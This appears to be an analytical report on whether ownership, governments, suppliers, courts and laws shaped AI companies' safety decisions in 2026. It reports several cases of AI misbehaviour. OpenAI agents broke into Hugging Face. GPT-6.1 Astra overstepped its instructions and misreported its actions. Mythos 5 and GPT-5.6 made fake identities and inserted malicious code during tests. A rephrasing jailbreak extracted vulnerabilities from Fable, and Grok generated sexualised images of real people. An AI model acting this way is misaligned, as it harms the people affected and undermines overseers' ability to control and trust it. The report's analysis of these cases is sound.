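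Broadcom has another reason to want Anthropic to keep earning revenue. A separate company bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that company's roughly $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders.

The listing made many of these arrangements public, but incompletely. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which its prospectus never mentions.

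Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. They mostly use this freedom to get better products. Mowshowitz attributes slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to models that users disliked and to stronger competition from OpenAI. A business that wants a cheaper or more capable model usually gains little from another month of testing for dangers to other people, so ordinary customers tend to push for faster releases.

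### How Amazon helped take two models offline

Suppliers can also help bring about restrictions on a company's products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), media reports traced the order to Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found that rephrasing a question could make Fable reveal software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told the White House. Some reports said Amazon had told Anthropic first.

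Anthropic called the flaw minor and said rival models could produce the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model that writes secure code. They also objected because defenders were using the models to find flaws in their own software.

Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $25 billion more, so it had a lot to lose. It also sells competing models, and one analyst told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as the enemy. Whatever its motive, Amazon had apparently helped to take Anthropic's two newest models off the market, even though it had no ordinary shareholder votes. No shareholder proposal on AI has had a comparable effect. Amazon's access to the White House mattered more than its stake, since only the government could issue the order.

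### The Department of War's ultimatum

Earlier that year, the government had used its position as a customer to put pressure on Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither see how the department used the models nor switch them off.

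In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

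On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic could have absorbed the loss of the contract itself, whose maximum value over two years was about 1% of the $16.8 billion the company took in during the third quarter of 2026.

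The order to contractors was far more dangerous to Anthropic. An aircraft maker that used Claude only for payroll might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the dispute, and one switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing at least half its revenue from military contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026.

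### Two courts reach opposite answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She noted that the department had told Anthropic "we are very close here" in contract talks the day after formally designating it a risk. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

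A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried about restricted models shutting down during military operations. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in department work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

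The appeals judges disagreed about whether a "supply chain risk" requires bad intent. The statute covers people who "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the test is what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive, subversive acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that under the majority's reading, a company that openly insists on limits in its contract could count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court, but the dissent makes the same point.

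The majority's concern has some basis, because a developer could train a future model to refuse certain military tasks. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. The department also tests each new version before using it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch.

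Anthropic's ownership probably made its refusal easier. The company was still private, its directors could lawfully put the mission ahead of profit, and no outside investor could replace most of them. Directors of an ordinary listed company could also have refused, but they would have had to worry about a falling share price and perhaps a contested board election. Some investors, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Investor Advocates for Social Justice, supported Anthropic in the Washington case.

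But the structure did not reduce the penalty. The department could also find other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic kept its limits, but that did not by itself prevent the uses it objected to.

Government pressure on Anthropic was inconsistent. While the designation was in dispute, Anthropic was discussing its Mythos model with White House officials, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. Agencies that needed the model for cybersecurity had little interest in punishing Anthropic as a warning to other companies.

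### Laws that apply whoever owns the company

A founder with a majority of the votes can defeat a shareholder proposal but still has to obey the law. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes its strictest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Because these thresholds don't depend on ownership, the law applies equally to a listed company, a founder-controlled company and a charity's subsidiary.

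The table shows the main state laws. The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois details from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
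| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |

These laws partly fill a gap in securities rules, which do not specifically require companies to report a dangerous model. But California defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's computers but only read some files might not qualify. Reports go to the state's emergency services office, which does not have to publish them individually.

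The fines are small. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Publicity and the risk of further lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents. A stock market listing strengthens them, because investors could also sue if the company's published safety framework misled them about an important risk.

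The Illinois audits could matter more than the fines, since developers now mostly judge their own compliance. The audits' effect will depend largely on who the auditors are, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

Ownership can still affect which companies the laws cover. A private laboratory funded by investors could train a very capable model while selling nothing, which would keep it under California's $500 million revenue threshold. It would have lighter duties there than a company with many customers, although its model might be just as dangerous.

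### What the 2026 lawsuits seek

States have also sued under older laws that were not written for AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

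California's suit of 16 November concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state blames inadequate safeguards for the attack and calls it foreseeable. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal documents about what staff knew. Those documents would matter particularly because OpenAI is private and has published little about the warnings its safety committee received. California also has powers over the OpenAI Foundation, as a charity, that it does not have over Meta or Microsoft.

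The broadest case came on 12 November, when Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. The defendants include companies controlled by a charity, by a trust and by founders, so none of these forms of control kept a developer from being sued.

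That suit faces a difficult start because, since 2004, private plaintiffs using this California law have had to show that the practice cost them money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing it spent resources responding to the practice. Even if the plaintiffs meet it, a judge would have to be willing to halt an industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. The state suits concern injuries and a break-in that have already occurred, so they are easier to prove but less likely to stop a new model.

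### Google's workers in 2018 and AI workers in 2026

In 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

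The staff won even though Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a majority of the votes at Google's parent company. Google needed researchers whom its competitors also wanted, and the Maven contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, though employees anticipated far more in internal emails. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025.

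The largest worker campaign of 2026 targeted governments. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Google's staff had wanted their employer to give up one contract, which it could do alone. A company that slowed its research alone might fall behind, so it made sense for the letter's signatories to ask governments to act.

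The letter was also easier for executives to support because its request was to governments. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him, according to Axios. The letter may have influenced them, or they may have agreed already. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not pace development alone. But in November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run by at least six weeks.

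Workers have also taken sides in disputes between a company and the government. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professionals from openly debating AI's dangers.

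### How employee shares affect dissent

Most AI developers pay staff partly in shares, which employees typically earn over several years. Suppose a researcher is granted $4 million of shares, to be earned evenly over four years, and is dismissed after one year for criticising a release. The researcher keeps $1 million and loses $3 million. If the criticism delayed a profitable model, the remaining shares might also fall in value.

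Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the terms after the news site Vox exposed them.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's employees lose their Class E voting shares if they join a competitor. The loss would be mostly symbolic for a safety researcher who resigned in protest and moved to Google DeepMind, because the shares have no monetary value.

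A stock market listing makes employees less dependent on managers but also gives them a financial reason not to protest. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges or permits a sale, which gives managers another favour to grant or withhold. At a listed company, staff can sell earned shares without asking once any initial restrictions expire, and someone with $5 million in savings can better afford to resign. But employees who still hold shares can also lose money if the price falls when a protest makes the news.

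Workers have more power when they are harder to replace, as the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI showed. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If that plan succeeds, researchers will be easier to replace and their threats to walk out will be less effective, though their shares could become more valuable.

### State influence over Chinese developers

The Chinese government can influence AI companies without owning much of them, mainly because developers need its permission to operate. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a public chatbot that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules apply to private companies such as DeepSeek and listed ones such as Zhipu.

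The testing standard used for registration shows what the government wants. Under a 2024 version, developers had to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes challenges to the political system. The standard also covers discrimination and breaches of privacy. The rules can delay a release, but a model could pass by avoiding political subjects and still help someone attack a computer network.

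The state can also influence which chips a private developer uses. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use chips from China's Huawei instead of America's Nvidia. DeepSeek had persistent trouble training its next model on Huawei chips, went back to Nvidia's for training and released the model later than planned. The company faced this pressure even though its founder controlled it, and the pressure had more to do with industrial policy than with safety.

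Sometimes the state takes a small stake with unusual rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and developer of the Doubao chatbot, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Amazon and Google have much larger stakes in Anthropic but no right to a board seat. There is no public record of a golden share at DeepSeek, and the registration rules reduce the need for one.

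In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply when a company runs restricted models on computers abroad, but not when foreigners use them through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. Under the draft, how a company distributes its models would matter more than whether it is private or publicly traded.

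## Do AI companies with different owners make different safety decisions?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with a body that exists to protect a mission, made the best-known safety delays of 2026 and get the highest marks from outside reviewers. But executives announced those delays, and there is no public sign that the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust asked for them. The founders who control Google, Meta and xAI have intervened more visibly, mostly to push for faster releases or fewer restrictions. There are too few companies to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of founders' beliefs and product risks, which also differ between them.

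### OpenAI cancels a release

OpenAI slowed its work several times in the second half of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and expand its monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. It also said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would test Astra more and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

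On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back with the user. An agent with these faults might delete files the user never mentioned and then report only the work it was asked to do.

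Press accounts attribute the cancellation to OpenAI's internal tests and do not mention the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. The committee may have acted privately, since the public learned of its two earlier requests for delays only from testimony in Musk's lawsuit. But a company with a different owner might have made the same choice, because OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to cancel. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides the fact, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny over the July break-in.

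OpenAI also delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 because the US government wanted time to assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Until 9 July, OpenAI offered the model only to "trusted partners". Anthropic had already faced restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so officials treated OpenAI, which has a nonprofit parent, and Anthropic, which has a trust, in much the same way.

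### Anthropic delays its next model

In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough to keep going. OpenAI announced its pause days later, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. By 2 September, Anthropic had also announced a temporary slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Neither company's controlling body changed that summer, so ownership cannot explain why Anthropic changed its mind within weeks.

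Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, eleven days after its listing. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

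Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He described the decision as Anthropic's own and did not credit the trust with it.

Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a six-week delay to one Anthropic training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and its staff can use the time to find better training methods, which would let the later run catch up. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, and thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

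Another Anthropic promise could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These estimates are very uncertain, but they show that a short wait repeated for every model can have more effect than a longer delay to a single model.

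A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but moving 100 specialists would be an expensive way to fake a pause, and many employees would know the truth. The listing also deters deception, because investors could sue if Anthropic had knowingly misled them about something important to its share price.

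Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, after dipping below the $83 offering price the week before. But Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors. Investors may have liked that proposal, or thought a six-week delay was too small to matter.

### What the founders of Google and Meta did

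At Google, Page and Brin are known to have intervened mainly to speed things up. Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it widely, partly because of the risk to its reputation. The New York Times reported that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the founders met executives, reviewed the company's AI strategy and approved plans to add chatbot features to search. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. Brin complained in a 2025 memo that Google was making "nanny products" with too many filters, according to The Verge.

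Google has also withdrawn a feature under pressure. In February 2024 it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users found that it depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. It began restoring the feature six months later. Many critics thought Google had been too cautious about offending people, so the suspension does not show that outsiders wanted stronger safeguards. Executives explained the decision publicly, and there is no sign that either founder ordered it.

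Meta's best-documented safety case concerns children. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. According to court documents made public that month and reported by Reuters, Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for chatbot companions. Meta said New Mexico, which had sued the company, was choosing its evidence selectively.

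Meta also postponed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025, but The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to make it good enough, so the delay is weak evidence of Meta's attitude to safety.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of the images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

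xAI was still a private company under Musk's control. CNN reported that he had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok and that three members of its small safety team had recently left. On 6 January, while the images were spreading, xAI announced that investors had put in another $20 billion. They had probably agreed to the deal before the scandal grew, but there is no public sign that any of them made the money depend on better safeguards.

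Three days later, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. A spokesman for the British prime minister called this insulting to victims because it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January, X said it would stop everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok to put real people in revealing clothing.

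The timing suggests that governments had much more influence than investors. The fix was also incomplete. After the announcement, Grok still produced sexualised images in most of the Reuters reporters' attempts, even when they told it that the person had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests. Google and Meta also have controlling founders, so founder control did not make the episode inevitable, but it meant that nobody inside xAI could overrule Musk when he preferred loose restrictions.

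### Who made the decisions

The table summarises what the public knows about the role of each company's controlling owner.

| Company | Decision | Role of the controlling owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No public sign that the Foundation took part |
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining, November 2026 | No public sign that the trust took part |
| Google | Added chatbot features to search, from late 2022 | Page and Brin approved plans |
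| Google | Suspended pictures of people, February 2024 | No public sign that Page or Brin took part |
| Meta | Suspended teenagers' access to AI characters, January 2026 | Zuckerberg had reportedly rejected parental controls earlier |
| xAI | Restricted Grok's image editing, January 2026 | Musk controlled the company and had reportedly opposed restrictions |

Zuckerberg and Musk both control and run their companies, so these cases don't show what they did as owners and what they did as managers. The trust and the Foundation may also have done more than the table shows, because a trustee may persuade a director over the phone, while a founder who argues with staff leaves messages that can leak or appear in court.

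### How outside reviewers grade the companies

Individual decisions are hard to compare, because a cancelled model and a restricted image tool involve different risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to compare companies more systematically by having an independent panel of technical and governance experts grade nine developers in six areas. The areas in the previous summer's edition were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The reviewers use public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, though three of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition did not answer it, according to Fortune (2025).

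The grades follow the American school system, in which an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0. The 2025 scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the numerical scores for 2026 come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Who controls it | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
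| OpenAI | A nonprofit | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's two founders together | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Its founder | D (1.06) | Passed, in fourth place |
| Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu | No single founder with most of the votes | Zhipu F (0.62); Alibaba not graded | Passed, in fifth and sixth place |
| xAI | Its founder | D (1.23) | F, in seventh place |
| DeepSeek | Its founder | F (0.37) | F |
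| Mistral | Founders and private investors | Not graded | F, in last place |

The company with a trust and the company with a nonprofit parent came first and second in both years. Part of this could be circular, since the 2025 edition counted a company's structure as an indicator of good governance. But structure was one of 30 indicators, and if all of them counted equally, the difference between an A and an F on it would change a company's overall score by only 0.13. Anthropic led Google by 0.65 in 2026.

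The index measures what companies publish and promise more directly than how their models behave. Companies that answer the survey in detail may also score better than equally careful companies that don't. The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development in 2023, so it has its own view of what a responsible company should do.

Tests of the models themselves can give a different impression. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the activity and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two actions, although Anthropic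 had the better grade. (A count of this kind also depends on how many tests each model went through.)

Companies with different owners have retreated from some of the same important promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The same four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Competition and government demand affected all four, and neither a trust nor a nonprofit parent prevented the retreat.

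### Different models from the same company

A company's models can behave differently even when its owner stays the same. OpenAI found in internal tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Milwaukee Sun. The Foundation controlled OpenAI throughout 2026, so a change of owner cannot explain the difference, which more likely came from training.

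Such differences can mislead anyone who compares companies by testing one model from each. Suppose a company's best model cheated in 10% of test runs and its cheaper model in 40%, while a rival's only model cheated in 25%. The company would seem more careless than its rival if only its cheaper model were tested, and more careful if only its best model were.

Ownership could still influence which models a company is willing to sell. Tests revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, but people at OpenAI had to decide whether those faults were bad enough to cancel the release.

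### Why so few companies cannot settle the question

If luck alone decided the order of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places once in 36 times, because there are 36 possible pairs. Among the five companies with American parents, they would do so once in ten times. The result is suggestive, but luck is not the main alternative to ownership as an explanation.

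Founders' beliefs are a more plausible explanation for differences in safety decisions. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, then designed a trust to protect their mission. Their beliefs could have produced both the trust and the company's cautious decisions. Even with Zuckerberg's voting power and no trust, Amodei might still have delayed the next model. Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation and later dropped the status.

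Companies with different owners also differ in their products and age. Grok could post pictures directly to a large social network, so its failures spread faster than they would have in a tool for programmers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which care about reliability. Google is more than 20 years older than Anthropic and has other profitable products to protect. With five American companies and at least four differences between them, several explanations fit the grades equally well.

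The founder-controlled companies also differ widely from one another. Google scored 2.01 in 2026 while xAI failed, a larger gap than the one between Anthropic and Google. Anyone who attributes these results to founder control alone would have to explain why Google did so much better than xAI.

Companies also copy one another, which can hide a real effect of ownership. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. If Anthropic's trust led it to adopt a new safety test and Google copied the test to compete for staff, the two companies would look equally careful, even though Google might never have adopted the test without the trust.

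### What comparisons over time could show

Comparing how companies change over time, as the study of mine safety did, removes some of these problems, because a company's founders and products stay mostly the same.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, between the two summer editions of the index, and its score rose by 0.18 from one edition to the next. Anthropic's score rose by 0.02 and Google's by 0.25, an average of 0.135, without a comparable change in who controlled them. The restructuring might explain the roughly 0.05 points by which OpenAI's increase exceeded that average, but the difference is too small to mean much. The reviewers may also have changed how they judged some questions, and the 2026 edition came out before OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn.

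xAI offers a cleaner test of a stock market listing, because Musk controlled the company before and after it joined SpaceX in February 2026 and SpaceX listed in June. If its conduct improves over the next few years, greater disclosure could be one reason, since the person in charge has not changed. The fall in its grade is not yet evidence about the listing. The Grok episode happened before the merger, and the reviewers published their grades only weeks after SpaceX's shares began trading.

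The November delay is weak evidence of how going public affected Anthropic. The company had planned to start pretraining that month, so it may have decided on the delay before its shares began trading. A better test would measure something that recurs, such as how long the company spends testing each model between the end of training and release. Suppose that time fell from 60 days to 45 after the listing, and from 60 to 50 over the same period at OpenAI, which was still private. Competition might explain the ten-day drop at both companies, and the listing might explain Anthropic's additional five.

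Even that comparison would need care, because Anthropic may have changed its behaviour while preparing to list. It filed its draft prospectus in June 2026, so the "before" period should end before then. The comparison would also stop working if OpenAI listed or if the two companies began releasing very different kinds of models. New state laws would be less of a problem, since they apply to both.

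Outsiders could learn more from one well-documented disagreement than from several years of grades. If California's lawsuit produced records showing that OpenAI's executives wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra and the Foundation's committee stopped them, outsiders would know that nonprofit control had changed a decision. If the records instead showed that Jain's team cancelled Astra before the committee met, that would suggest that the company's managers made the decision.
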